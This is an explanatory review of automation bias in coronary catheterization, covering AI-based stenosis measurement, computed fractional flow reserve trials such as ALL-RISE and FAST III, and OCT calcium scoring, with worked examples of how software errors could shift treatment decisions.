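# Automation bias when clinicians use AI readings of stenosis, calcium and stent size during coronary procedures

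## What the software measures during a coronary procedure, and what automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants and to look less hard for contrary evidence. Psychologists first studied it in aviation. It now also arises in the catheterization laboratory, the X-ray room where cardiologists treat heart arteries from the inside. The usual treatment there is percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), in which an interventional cardiologist (the operator) opens a narrowed heart artery through a catheter and usually leaves behind a stent, a small mesh tube that holds the artery open. Software can measure the narrowing on the X-ray image, outline calcium in the artery wall and supply the dimensions the operator uses to choose the stent. Its readings are often good but sometimes wrong, and the operator has to decide during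 the procedure how far to follow them.

Few researchers have studied that decision in coronary procedures. Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from other areas of medicine or from other fields. Coronary studies do provide the evidence on what the software measures and how well cardiologists judge arteries without it.

### One procedure from start to finish

PCI starts with an angiogram. The operator passes a catheter from the wrist or groin to the opening of a coronary artery, injects contrast dye and records short X-ray videos from several angles. The dye fills the lumen, the channel through which blood flows, so the videos show the channel's outline but little of the artery wall. Within seconds of each injection, the operator decides whether the view is good enough and where the artery narrows. *CathAI* (Avram, Olgin and colleagues, 2023) described software that identifies the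 viewing angle and the artery in these videos, draws a box around each narrowing and estimates its severity. It takes three to five seconds per video and about 35 seconds for a whole examination. A newer model, described in *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* (Harrabi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), analyzes all the videos of an examination together and also detects clots, complete blockages and calcium.

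Next the operator judges how tight the narrowing is. The usual measure is diameter stenosis, the percentage by which the narrowest point is smaller than the reference diameter, which is the diameter of the least diseased artery just before or after the narrowing:

diameter stenosis = (1 − narrowest diameter ÷ reference diameter) × 100%

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Coronary stenosis assessment*, show a right coronary artery with a reference diameter of 2.6 mm and a narrowest point of 1.0 mm, which is a 62% narrowing (1 − 1.0/2.6). Cardiologists judged the same narrowing by eye to be 80%. The calculated figure also depends heavily on where the reference diameter is measured. If the reference had come from a diseased stretch only 2.2 mm wide, the same narrowest point would have given 55%.

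These differences can change the treatment. Under the American guideline that Yu and colleagues cite, a narrowing of 70% or more (50% in the left main artery) is severe enough to treat in a patient with typical angina, while one between 40% and 69% needs a blood flow test first. A reading of 80% therefore makes this patient a candidate for a stent, but with a reading of 62% the operator should test blood flow before deciding.

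Most operators make this estimate by eye. Quantitative coronary angiography (QCA) is a computer-assisted alternative, but it still depends on manual input (van der Valk, van der Loo and colleagues, 2026, *The current state of artificial intelligence-based invasive coronary angiography image analysis*). AI-QCA automates much of that work. The software outlines the artery on the X-ray image and measures it, and some versions also choose the best frame from the video. The operator still chooses the filming angle, and a poor choice can lead to a poor reading.

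Fractional flow reserve (FFR) tests whether a borderline narrowing limits blood flow. As Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) describe in *Differences in severity of diffuse and focal coronary stenosis*, the operator threads a wire with a pressure sensor past the narrowing, then gives nitroglycerin to prevent spasm and a second drug to raise flow to its maximum. FFR is the pressure beyond the narrowing divided by the pressure before it, so pressures of 75 and 100 mmHg give an FFR of 0.75. A value of 0.80 or below is usually taken to mean that the narrowing limits flow. The test requires extra equipment and skill. Avram and colleagues put the use of such additional tests, whether pressure measurement or imaging from inside the artery, at under 10–20% of angiograms.

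Computed indices estimate the same ratio from the angiogram, without a wire, and not all of them use AI. Marchetta, Granata and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds in *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes*. Some versions of the quantitative flow ratio (QFR) reconstruct the artery in three dimensions and apply equations from fluid mechanics. Other systems use machine learning; one was trained on more than 27,000 synthetic arteries for which its developers had already calculated the pressures. Automation bias can occur with any automated output, so an operator can over-trust either kind, but the two can fail for different reasons. In the randomized trial ALL-RISE, procedures lasted 39 minutes with a computed index and 42 minutes with a pressure wire, according to the 2026 review *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*.

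If the operator decides to treat, they next choose whether to image the artery from the inside first. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light and intravascular ultrasound (IVUS) uses sound, each from a thin catheter that the operator draws back through the vessel. OCT shows the inner surface in finer detail, including clots and torn plaque, while IVUS reliably measures the whole vessel and how much plaque it holds. On suitable images the operator can find the external elastic lamina (EEL), the outer boundary of the artery's middle layer, and measure the vessel's true size behind the plaque, which the angiogram cannot show. One pullback yields hundreds of frames, which someone has to interpret during the procedure. Software outlines the lumen and the EEL on each frame. Marchetta and colleagues describe an IVUS program that grades a whole vessel for calcium and one type of plaque in under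 eight seconds. Commercial versions include Boston Scientific's AVVIGO+ and Abbott's Ultreon 3.0, which received its American clearance and European CE mark in April 2026.

A hard ring of calcium can keep a stent from opening fully, so the operator checks how far the calcium extends around and along the artery. The software can outline the calcium and measure its arc in degrees and its length. If the calcium is extensive, an ordinary balloon may not be enough, and the operator may grind the calcium down with a rotating burr (rotational atherectomy) or crack it with pressure waves (intravascular lithotripsy). Both procedures add time and some risk, and both have to be done before the stent is placed.

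The operator then chooses a stent length and diameter from the manufactured sizes, positions the stent and expands it with a balloon. The expansion takes well under a minute and is hard to undo. To help with sizing, AI-QCA measures a reference diameter and the lesion length, while OCT and IVUS software measures the diameter of the lumen and sometimes that of the EEL, which is larger.

Last, the operator checks the result, mainly by measuring the minimal stent area (the smallest cross-section inside the deployed stent, in square millimetres) and looking for malapposition, where struts do not touch the artery wall. If the stent looks too narrow or malapposed, the operator can inflate a larger balloon inside it. OCT and IVUS software can measure the area and mark the malapposed struts within moments of a new pullback. To check the stent on the angiogram alone, some laboratories use programs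 that average several frames to make it easier to see. This is ordinary image processing, not AI.

### Measurements, highlighted findings and recommendations

Across these steps the software produces three kinds of output, and an operator might go wrong differently with each. A measurement is a number or an outline, such as a diameter stenosis of 62%, which the operator can compare with the image it came from. A highlighted finding is a mark that draws attention to something, such as a box around a narrowing or a colour over loose struts. The operator can check these marks, but if the software misses a finding, there is no mark to check. A recommendation names a device or an action, such as a balloon of a certain size or lithotripsy before stenting. It is based on measurements and a rule for acting on them, and the operator may not see either.

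*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) makes a similar distinction between a navigation system that shows where an implant sits and an AI system that indicates where it should sit. In coronary work, automated measurements and highlights are much further along than automated advice, and Marchetta and colleagues describe such advice on calcium treatment as still investigational. The distinction is small in practice, though, because stents come in fixed sizes and displaying a reference diameter of 3.0 mm is close to suggesting a 3.0 mm stent.

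### Why cardiologists wanted a second opinion from software

Cardiologists often disagree about how severe a narrowing is on the same angiogram. When Avram and colleagues had two expert readers grade 464 randomly sampled videos from Ottawa, their estimates differed by 15.7 percentage points on average, and in 16.8% of cases they disagreed on whether the narrowing reached 70%. In *Evaluation of stenoses using AI video models applied to coronary angiography*, the severity in routine clinical reports differed by an average of 21 points from what two experts gave when they re-read 965 videos.

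Papers most often quote a range of 7.6% to 22.5% for this variability. Harrabi and colleagues used it in October 2026 and *CathAI* used it three years earlier, but both papers took it from older work. The Ottawa comparison is the better guide to recent practice, although it included only two readers.

The disagreement is systematic, because visual estimates tend to be higher than QCA measurements. In the 368 patients whom Yu and colleagues studied, visual estimates exceeded QCA by 4.5 to 5.8 points, depending on whether they counted by segment, vessel or patient. Wang and colleagues found a much larger gap in 334 narrowings, 57.3% by eye against 41.3% by QCA. Their readers judged 16 of those narrowings to be 70% or above, but none measured that high by QCA. Wang and colleagues studied mostly long, moderate narrowings at one hospital and found that readers overestimate long narrowings more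 than short ones, which probably explains part of the difference between the two studies.

An older American study falls in between. Nallamothu and colleagues reported in 2013 that visual readings were 8.2 points above QCA, and that 56 of the 213 narrowings (26.3%) that physicians had called 70% or more measured below 70% on QCA. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Interpreting angiograms*, the journal's editorialists saw this as progress since the 1990s.

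QCA is an imperfect standard of comparison because it measures the same silhouette that clinicians judge by eye. Wang and colleagues' data provide some independent support for it, since every patient also had FFR measured. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, QCA scored 0.74 at identifying arteries with limited flow, and visual assessment scored 0.69. QCA is therefore somewhat closer to what matters for the patient, but it is far from enough to establish whether flow is limited.

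The harm from misreading is harder to estimate. Avram and colleagues cite estimates that it may contribute to inappropriate surgery in 17% of bypass patients and inappropriate stents in at least 10% of stent patients. *Automated stenosis estimation of coronary angiographies using end-to-end learning* (2025) cites guidelines that put unnecessary PCI at only 1–2% and unnecessary bypass surgery at 10–15%. The figures roughly agree on surgery but differ widely on stents. Both papers take the view that reading by eye could be improved, which is the case for using the software.

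### Where the concept of automation bias comes from

Aircraft had automated warnings and flight controls long before hospitals had much automation, and the first systematic research on automation bias studied the people who used these aircraft systems. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka gave the concept its standard form. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This means they rely on the cue instead of checking as they otherwise would. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who added that people with automated cues seem less likely to look for other information.

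In a 1997 paper that Vaishya and Vaish summarize, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished four ways people interact with automation: use, misuse (relying on it too much), disuse (neglecting it when it would help) and abuse (automating a task without regard for the people who must work with the result). Misuse leads to two kinds of mistake that are still known by the same names.

A commission error is a mistake made by following a wrong automated output. For example, the software might take its reference diameter from a diseased stretch of artery, and the operator might accept it and implant a stent that is too small. An omission error is a mistake made by failing to notice or act on something because the software did not flag it. For example, the software might leave an arc of calcium unmarked, so the operator does not look for it and the stent fails to open. Both kinds of error have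 been found in medicine outside cardiology, for instance among people who received wrong computer advice in the experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*.

Bittencourt's editorial in a Brazilian cardiology journal, *Você Vai Avisá-los Quando Estiverem Errados* (2025), gives two examples from reading electrocardiograms. A clinician may copy a finding from the machine's printout into the report despite not seeing it in the tracing. Or the clinician may stop examining the part of the tracing that reveals a major heart attack unless the machine has flagged it. Bittencourt calls the reduced attention in the second example automation complacency and distinguishes it from the preference for the machine's answer. The two often occur together, and many definitions of automation bias cover both.

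An override is a decision that departs from the software's measurement or advice, whether or not the decision is right. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct outputs. An operator who saw the 62% in the example above, preferred his own figure of 80% and placed a stent without testing the flow would have overridden the software. If the software's measurement was accurate, he would also have under-relied on it.

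### Anchoring and justified trust

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees or hears. That number can come from software or from a colleague who calls out "eighty" before anyone has looked closely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists anchoring on a first suggestion among the mental shortcuts that slow, deliberate thinking can counteract. Anchoring can add to automation bias when the software's number comes first. It can also cause under-reliance on the software, because an operator who has already settled on 80% by eye may barely revise that estimate when the screen shows 62%. To separate anchoring from automation bias, an experimenter would have to show the same wrong number at the same moment and vary only whether it came from a machine or a person.

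Justified trust is hard to distinguish from automation bias because in both cases the operator agrees with the software. Suppose operators misjudge 20 of 100 narrowings by eye and the software misjudges 10. An operator who always follows the software makes 10 errors, all of them commission errors, but half as many as by eye. Counting the wrong readings that operators accept therefore cannot establish bias. Operators show bias when they accept a reading despite available evidence against it, such as an outline that clearly doesn't follow the edge of the artery, or when they don't look at the outline at all.

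There is evidence from coronary imaging that following the software can be right. In one study that van der Valk and colleagues review, readers who saw outlines drawn by AI agreed with QCA in 60.4% of their estimates, compared with 30.1% without the outlines. But some tools deserve more trust than others. The model in *Evaluation of stenoses using AI video models applied to coronary angiography* differed from the experts by 19 points on average, hardly better than the 21 points for routine reports. Automation researchers use the term "calibrated trust", which Vaishya and Vaish trace to work by John Lee and Katrina See. It means that people should rely on a system as much as its actual abilities and limits justify, which requires knowing what those are.

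### What might raise or lower the bias in the laboratory

Several features of the catheterization laboratory could plausibly affect how much operators rely on the software. These are hypotheses, and the evidence for them comes mostly from other settings.

Divided attention is the most obvious candidate. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) reports that people miss a system's errors most often when it has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. During PCI, the operator handles the catheter while monitoring the patient's blood pressure, heart rhythm and dye dose, sometimes at night while the patient is having a heart attack. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (2023) also reports that overload, complexity and fatigue worsen automation bias. If reliability makes people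 less attentive, better software might make the remaining errors harder to catch, a possibility Bittencourt also raises.

Operators may also be less likely to double-check a reading of "62%" than one of "about 70%", even though the more precise figure is also uncertain and changes with the choice of reference. Whether they actually give more weight to the precise number is an open question.

Unlike many users of automation, coronary operators can check a reading by a second method before acting on it. They can film the artery from another angle, pass a pressure wire, or run an OCT or IVUS catheter. After stenting, the same imaging soon shows whether the stent size was right. These checks should weaken automation bias if operators use them, but they may not, for two reasons. First, checking takes effort. In a large data-labelling experiment unrelated to medicine, which Bengio and colleagues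 cite, people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. Second, operators normally decide whether to order another test by how severe the narrowing looks on the angiogram. If they rely on a software reading instead and it is falsely low, they may see no reason to test or to place a stent, and without a stent there will be no post-stenting images to reveal the mistake.

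## Judging how narrow an artery is and whether to treat it

The diameter stenosis measured by AI-QCA often determines whether operators test blood flow, and a computed FFR often determines whether they place a stent. Researchers have measured the accuracy of both readings in some detail, but they have rarely recorded what operators do when a reading is wrong.

### How AI-QCA arrives at a percentage

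Much of the published evidence on commercial AI-QCA concerns MPXA-2000, a program from the Korean company Medipixel. The program selects an image, outlines the artery, estimates how wide the artery would be without the narrowing, and computes the percentage stenosis. An error at any step carries through to the final figure.

The operator's choice of filming angle matters because an X-ray shows only the artery's shadow. A channel that disease has squeezed into an oval can look tight from one side and nearly normal from another. According to Moon, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence–Based Automated Quantitative Coronary Angiography Compared to Intravascular Ultrasound*, the software picks a frame from the chosen video by densitometry, a measure of how strongly the contrast dye shows up. If the dye hasn't fully filled the artery, a healthy stretch can look narrow.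 The software also reads a scale from the image file to convert pixels into millimetres. A wrong scale makes every measurement in millimetres wrong but leaves the percentage narrowing unchanged, because it multiplies both diameters equally.

Three neural networks then mark the pixels that belong to the artery, and the software combines their results by majority vote. Developers usually grade such outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the software's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect match scores 1. Moon and colleagues give MPXA-2000 a score of 0.92, from an unpublished test. *Deep learning segmentation of major vessels in X-ray coronary angiography*, which describes the networks behind the product, reported an average of 0.917, with 93.7% of images scoring above 0.8.

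A good score can hide an important error, because most of the outlined area belongs to wide, healthy stretches. The artery described earlier has a reference diameter of 2.6 mm and narrows to 1.0 mm. The software reports 54% narrowing instead of 62% if the outline is 0.2 mm too wide at the narrowest point, and 69% if it is 0.2 mm too narrow. Nobre de Menezes (2024) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Invasive Coronary Angiography and Physiology* that narrowed segments are also harder to outline than healthy ones.

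AI-QCA did not work properly in 3 of the 50 patients whom Moon and colleagues first included, because their arteries crossed on the image. Accuracy can also fall on images from hospitals not represented in the training data. Only eight of the 60 studies of vessel outlining that van der Valk and colleagues reviewed tested on outside data. The loss was usually modest, but in one study the score fell from 0.82 to 0.74.

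Errors in the reference diameter are probably the hardest to notice. The software measures the channel's width along the outline and finds the narrowest point. It then estimates the reference diameter, which is how wide a healthy artery would be at that point, from the normal-looking stretches on either side. If disease runs along the whole artery, no healthy stretch exists, and the software understates the narrowing even when its outline is perfect. To catch this, an operator has to check whether the artery is healthy at the software's two reference markers, which the angiogram can't always show.

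The last step is a division, and it is only as good as the two diameters that go into it.

### How close the readings come to manual measurement and ultrasound

The main validation of this approach against manual QCA is In Kim, Roh and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence-based quantitative coronary angiography of major vessels using deep-learning* (2024). They trained their software on 7,658 images and tested it on 676 others, from 370 patients, in which expert analysts had measured the narrowings by hand. According to Marchetta and colleagues, the software found 995 (89.2%) of the 1,115 narrowings the analysts had marked. For 892 of those 995, its diameter stenosis was within 10 percentage points of the analysts' figure.

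The paper's abstract gives the 892 cases as 80%, which is their share of all 1,115 narrowings. They make up 89.6% of the narrowings that the software found. For every 100 narrowings, the software measured about 80 to within 10 points, measured nine less accurately and missed 11.

The misses were more frequent in the far ends of the arteries and among mild narrowings, where treatment is less often in question. An operator who left the search to the software would still make an omission error whenever a missed narrowing mattered. People had selected the frames by hand, which made the test easier than a real procedure in that respect. The investigators also did not evaluate diffuse disease separately, although the reference diameter is least reliable there. Three of them reported consulting or advisory ties to Medipixel.

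Ten percentage points is a wide tolerance for a number that operators compare with a cutoff. A narrowing of 65%, which calls for a flow test under the American guideline described earlier, could be read as 75% and still count as a good match. The software matched the analysts more closely on diameters, where its readings accounted for 86% of the variation in their narrowest diameters and 84% in their reference diameters. It accounted for only 69% of the variation in diameter stenosis, which combines the errors in both diameters, and 44% in lesion length.

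IVUS offers a more independent check. Moon and colleagues compared MPXA-2000 with IVUS in 54 narrowings from 47 patients at one Korean hospital. The two methods' measurements of the artery's cross-section had a correlation of 0.80 beyond the narrowing, 0.57 before it and 0.52 at its narrowest point, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The correlation was only 0.29 for the percentage by which the narrowing reduced the cross-section.

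Most of the disagreement came from where the software placed the borders of the narrowing. It tended to set the far border too early, mistaking mildly diseased artery for normal, so it reported shorter narrowings and smaller reference vessel sizes than IVUS did. In one right coronary artery, it reported two narrowings where IVUS showed a single continuous one.

When the investigators moved the borders to match the ultrasound, the correlations for all three cross-sections improved, but the correlation for the percentage did not. It was 0.21, close to the 0.22 for manual QCA against IVUS. This part of the error therefore comes from the angiogram rather than the AI. An operator who checks AI-QCA against manual QCA may miss it, because both methods measure the same image and can agree on a wrong value.

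### How cardiologists used the software

In *Cardiologist user experience of artificial intelligence-based quantitative coronary angiography* (Kwon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), ten interventional cardiologists from ten Korean centres used the MPXA-2000 software on stored angiograms from 180 patients, none from their own hospitals. An expert analyst measured the same angiograms by hand. All the patients had stable disease in a single vessel, and the investigators excluded complete blockages, long diffuse narrowings and poor images, so the cardiologists saw few of the cases in which the software is most likely to fail.

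The cardiologists chose the same view as the analyst in 146 of the 180 angiograms (81%), and a frame within five frames of the analyst's in 117 (65%). This is weak evidence about reliance, because the investigators had told them which view and frame the analyst considered best, and the software also recommended a frame. A cardiologist who chose the analyst's frame may have followed the analyst, followed the software or decided independently.

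The cardiologists could also redraw the outline and change the borders of the narrowing. Kwon and colleagues write in their discussion that the cardiologists accepted the frame and made few changes to the outline in about two-thirds of the angiograms, but they give no count of edits in the results. They also don't report whether the outlines left unedited were correct. Cardiologists would probably make few edits if the outlines were good, but also if they didn't examine them closely.

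The time the cardiologists spent might help separate these explanations, but the paper is unclear about it. The results section reports 1.5 seconds per analysis with AI-QCA and 88 seconds for the analyst working by hand, while the discussion section reports "approximately 1.5 min per analysis". If the cardiologists took 1.5 seconds, they can hardly have inspected an outline, let alone corrected it, but that figure may cover only the computing time. If they took 1.5 minutes, the software saved no time. The sentence in the discussion is ambiguous, though, and may refer to the manual measurement, since 88 seconds is about 1.5 minutes.

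Nine of the ten cardiologists also filled in the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey with a maximum score of 100. Their average score was 66.7, in the upper part of the scale's marginal range. Two of the nine gave scores in the "not acceptable" range, and without them the average was 73.2. The survey measures how easy people find a program to use, not whether they trust its readings too much or too little. Medipixel helped fund the study.

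Marchetta and colleagues describe a small pilot in which four interventional cardiologists made 60 assessments of AI-generated and manual QCA. They correctly told the two apart in 43 assessments (72%) and agreed more closely with the manual version in 42 (70%), which hints that cardiologists do not automatically prefer the AI version. During a procedure, though, an operator normally has no other measurement to compare with the software's.

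### How AI outlines change the operator's own estimate

An outline can influence an operator even when the software shows no number. In *Segmentation of X-ray coronary angiography with an artificial intelligence deep learning model* (2023), Nobre Menezes, Silva and colleagues asked four operators from four Portuguese centres to estimate 123 narrowings by eye. The operators first used the ordinary angiogram images then, at least a week later and in a different order, versions in which AI had redrawn the artery in white on a black background. The investigators compared both sets of estimates with QCA.

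The average estimate fell from 77% on the ordinary images to 59% on the AI-outlined ones, while the average QCA measurement was 56%. All four operators moved in the same direction, by between 16 and 24 points. The outlines thus removed most of the overestimation. The thesis by Nobre de Menezes breaks the results down by severity:

| Stenosis on QCA | Average on QCA | Average estimate, ordinary image | Average estimate, AI outline | Estimates in the same severity group as QCA, ordinary image | Estimates in the same severity group as QCA, AI outline |
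|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 41% | 61% | 41% | 25% | 65% |
| 50–70% | 60% | 83% | 63% | 7% | 46% |
| Above 70% | 74% | 95% | 81% | 100% | 89% |
| All | 56% | 77% | 59% | 30% | 60% |

The change matters most in the middle group, where it moves the average estimate from the guideline's range for treatment to its range for a flow test. The outlines had a drawback among the tightest narrowings, where 10 of the 88 estimates dropped out of the top group. Nobre de Menezes suggests that the channel looks smaller than it is because dye fills a narrowed segment poorly and leaves a blurred grey edge, which a sharp white outline removes.

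These operators did not show automation bias, because the outlines they followed were accurate. *Coronary X-ray angiography segmentation using Artificial Intelligence* reported an earlier test on the same images, which found no significant difference in diameter stenosis between the original and the AI-drawn versions. The operators also had no ordinary image beside the outline to check it against, and they were shown no figure, so a weight of advice cannot be calculated. The experiment does show that an outline can shift an experienced operator's estimate by about 20 points. A wrong outline would probably shift it too, but the investigators did not test one.

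Clinicians also do not necessarily judge blood flow better when their readings move closer to QCA. Members of the same Lisbon group examined this in *Non-invasive derivation of instantaneous free-wave ratio from invasive coronary angiography* (Oliveira, Vilela and colleagues, 2025). They used arteries in which a pressure wire had already measured the instantaneous wave-free ratio (iFR), which resembles FFR but is measured without a drug to raise flow. An iFR of 0.89 or below counts as flow-limiting. Three cardiologists with 7 to 12 years' experience judged whether each of 250 measurements was flow-limiting, first from an ordinary angiogram frame and then from an AI-outlined one.

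With the outlines, the cardiologists called fewer narrowings flow-limiting and so missed more of those that were. Their scores fell from 0.58–0.64 to 0.54–0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In the right coronary artery, they scored 0.47–0.49 with the outlines, no better than chance. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that in borderline narrowings the outline "somewhat overcorrects" the habit of overestimating. The cardiologists saw only single frames, much less information than they would have in practice, which may explain why they did poorly even without the outlines.

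### Computed FFR and the extra stents in ALL-RISE

AI outlines led operators to judge narrowings as milder, but in the largest recent trials of computed FFR, the software led to more treatment. *Angiography-Derived Fractional Flow Reserve to Guide PCI* (Fearon, Jeremias and colleagues, 2026) reports the ALL-RISE trial, which compared the FFRangio system with a pressure wire in 1,930 patients.

FFRangio needs three views of the artery. Ajay Kirtane, the trial's senior author, explained the steps in Cath Lab Digest's *The ALL-RISE Trial* (2026). The software suggests suitable views and traces the arteries, and the user marks the narrowing. A nurse or technologist can start the analysis, but the physician has to review the tracing before the software computes the values, which takes about a minute. Automation bias could affect this review. Kirtane said he seldom needs to adjust the tracing,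 which, like the low rate of editing in the Korean study, could mean either that the tracings are good or that physicians check them only lightly.

After one year, 64 patients in the FFRangio group and 65 in the pressure-wire group had died or had a heart attack or an unplanned repeat procedure. ACC's *ALL-RISE* (2026), a conference report from the American College of Cardiology, gives the rates as 6.9% and 7.1%, respectively, and Kirtane assigns them to the same groups. A later ACC article on the trial mistakenly attributes the 6.9% to patients tested with FFR and the 7.1% to patients tested with a resting pressure ratio such as iFR, but both of these were pressure-wire methods used within a single group.

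The same article reports that operators performed PCI, usually with a stent, on 44.3% of narrowings in the FFRangio group and 35.4% in the pressure-wire group. The FFRangio group therefore had about nine more treated narrowings for every 100 assessed, a relative increase of about 25%.

### How a small shift in a reading changes treatment

Operators in ALL-RISE could have produced this difference while using the software correctly. Under the protocol, they were to treat a narrowing if FFRangio was 0.80 or below and leave it alone if the value was higher (Al Asnag, 2026, *ALL-RISE*). In the other group, the cutoffs were 0.80 for FFR and 0.89 for resting ratios. When a cutoff determines treatment, a small systematic shift in the measured value can change the decision for patients near the cutoff.

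A small error in the software's readings can change many treatment decisions. Suppose the true FFR values of a large group of narrowings follow a bell curve with an average of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.08. About 35% of them are then at or below the treatment cutoff of 0.80. If the software's readings are all 0.02 too low, the average reading is 0.81 and about 45% are at or below the cutoff. Operators who follow the protocol exactly will treat about ten more narrowings per 100, without having ignored any warning sign.

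This differs from automation bias. Operators who use a pressure wire follow a number just as closely as those who use FFRangio, and the treatment rates in ALL-RISE do not show whether operators accepted values despite visible faults, such as a tracing that had strayed into a side branch. Automation bias can still add to the problem, because a shifted reading affects more patients when operators accept it more readily. Confirming borderline values with a wire would remove part of the shift.

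It is uncertain whether FFRangio reads too low. Oliveira and colleagues summarize an earlier validation, FAST-FFR, in which FFRangio correctly identified 93.5% of the narrowings that limited flow and 91.2% of those that did not. Applied to 100 narrowings of which 35 limit flow, those rates would produce about 33 true positives and six false positives, or 39 positive results in all. That accounts for roughly four of the nine extra treatments. The rest might come from differences between the validation and everyday use, or from the comparison, since many operators in the pressure-wire group could use a resting ratio instead of FFR.

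Other computed indices may err in the opposite direction. The machine-learning system trained on synthetic arteries had a sensitivity of 76.8% and a specificity of 94.3% in the study that Marchetta and colleagues cite. If 40 of 100 narrowings limited flow, it would flag only about 34. An operator who always followed it would treat too few narrowings, so it is not safe to assume that computed FFR leads to more stents.

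The similar outcomes in ALL-RISE do not show whether the extra procedures helped. Al Asnag suggests that many of the additional narrowings had values close to the cutoff, where earlier trials found similar results with immediate and deferred treatment. If so, the extra stents did little good or harm. The main outcome counted only unplanned repeat procedures, so the extra treatment at the start did not count against FFRangio. One year is also a short time to judge a permanent implant. The later ACC article raises the possibility of overtreatment.

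### FAST III and the FAVOR III trials

*Angiography-Based Physiology to Guide Coronary Revascularization* (Daemen, van der Eijk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a second large trial, FAST III. The trial compared pressure-wire measurements with vessel FFR (vFFR), which software calculates from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the artery. Patients at 37 European sites had narrowings of 30% to 80%, and operators in both groups treated those with a value of 0.80 or below, according to Cardiovascular News' *FAST III confirms non-inferiority of vFFR to wire-based lesion assessment*. After one year, 7.5% of patients in each group had died, had a heart attack or undergone another procedure. The uncertainty in the difference between the groups ranged from 2.3 percentage points in favour of vFFR to 2.2 points against it, within the 3-point margin the investigators had set in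 advance. Pie Medical Imaging and Siemens Healthineers funded the trial.

De Biase (2026), in *FFR or 3d-quantitative coronary angiography-based vessel-FFR guided revascularisation*, reports that operators again treated more patients when they used the software, but does not give the percentages. De Biase leaves open whether vFFR detected more narrowings that truly limited flow or shifted decisions systematically. Measuring the same narrowings with both methods would help answer this by showing whether the software's values were lower on average, and by how much. The trial also left out patients with very twisted or overlapping arteries, in whom vFFR would not have been accurate enough. Outside a trial, an operator has to recognize those patients and avoid using vFFR for them.

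FAVOR III Europe compared the quantitative flow ratio (QFR) with pressure-wire FFR and failed to show that patients did about as well with QFR. Oliveira and colleagues describe QFR as inferior to FFR in that trial. In FAVOR III China, however, patients did better when operators used QFR than when they relied on the angiogram alone. The two results are compatible, because QFR can improve on judgment by eye and still fall short of a pressure wire. The risk of trusting QFR therefore depends partly on what it replaces. A moderately accurate estimate may help an operator who would otherwise have used no flow test, but it may lead to worse decisions if it replaces a wire.

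A computed value does not always change what operators do. Marchetta and colleagues describe a randomized study of 202 patients who had already had the artery behind their heart attack or unstable angina treated and had narrowings elsewhere. Using QFR to assess the remaining narrowings did not significantly change how many patients received PCI, and it did not reduce complications over 12 months. The operators may already have been making conservative choices from the angiogram, which would have left few decisions for QFR to correct.

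It is still unclear why QFR did worse than FFR in the European trial. Al Asnag mentions differences in how the systems calculate flow and variation between the people who manually adjusted the software's output. A substudy of FAVOR III Europe suggested that QFR readings differed considerably between the participating hospitals and the central laboratory. If manual adjustment was part of the problem, some operators made the readings worse by correcting them, so frequent editing does not necessarily mean that people are using the software well.

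## Reading calcium and deciding whether to break it up before stenting

Calcium in the artery wall can stop a stent from opening fully. *A new optical coherence tomography-based calcium scoring system to predict stent underexpansion*, by Fujino, Mintz and colleagues, describes underexpansion as the most robust predictor of renewed narrowing and early clotting. Underexpansion is harder to correct than to prevent. To prevent it, the operator can grind or crack the calcium before stenting, which cardiologists call plaque modification.

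If the software misses calcium, the patient can be left with a stent that doesn't open, and if it marks calcium where there is none, it can lead the operator to use a burr or lithotripsy on an artery that didn't need it.

### How operators measure calcium

On OCT, calcium appears as a dark area with a sharp edge. Light passes through it, so the operator can usually see how thick it is. Ultrasound can't show the thickness because calcium reflects the sound and casts a shadow behind it.

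Operators measure the calcium's arc, its thickness in millimetres, and its length. The arc is the angle the calcium covers around the artery, seen from the centre of the lumen. Operators calculate the length by multiplying the number of frames that contain calcium by the distance between frames. A typical pullback records five frames per millimetre, so a 5 mm deposit appears in about 25 frames.

Fujino and colleagues combined these measurements into a score from 0 to 4. An arc above 180° adds two points, a thickness above 0.5 mm adds one and a length above 5 mm adds one. If there are several deposits, the one with the largest arc counts. They tested the score in 133 Japanese patients who had not had plaque modification. In lesions scoring 0 to 3, the typical stent expanded to 96% of the neighbouring artery's area. In the 24 lesions scoring 4, it expanded to only 78%. A score of 4 is now a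 common reason to consider plaque modification.

The score is sensitive to small errors. A deposit with an arc of 185°, a thickness of 0.6 mm and a length of 6 mm scores 4, but if the software reads the arc as 175°, the score drops to 2. The cutoffs are also approximate. Fujino and colleagues found that 188°, 0.75 mm and 7.1 mm best predicted poor expansion in the patients they used to derive the score, but they chose lower, rounder cutoffs.

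A score of 4 also does not mean that the stent will expand poorly. In 17 of those 24 lesions, the stent still reached at least 70% expansion without calcium modification. An operator who uses only a balloon after seeing a correct score of 4 has departed from the usual rule but has not necessarily made a mistake.

### What the software highlights

Most of the research on how cardiologists respond to calcium software concerns Ultreon, Abbott's OCT program. According to Abbott's product page *Ultreon™ 1.0 Software*, the program draws an orange arc around the cross-section wherever calcium covers at least 60° and marks the calcium's thickest point with a white triangle. It also shows the total arc and maximum thickness as numbers, which change as the operator moves through the frames. The current version, described in Abbott's *Ultreon™ 3.0 Software*, keeps the orange calcium display and adds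 blue for lipid, the fatty material in plaque.

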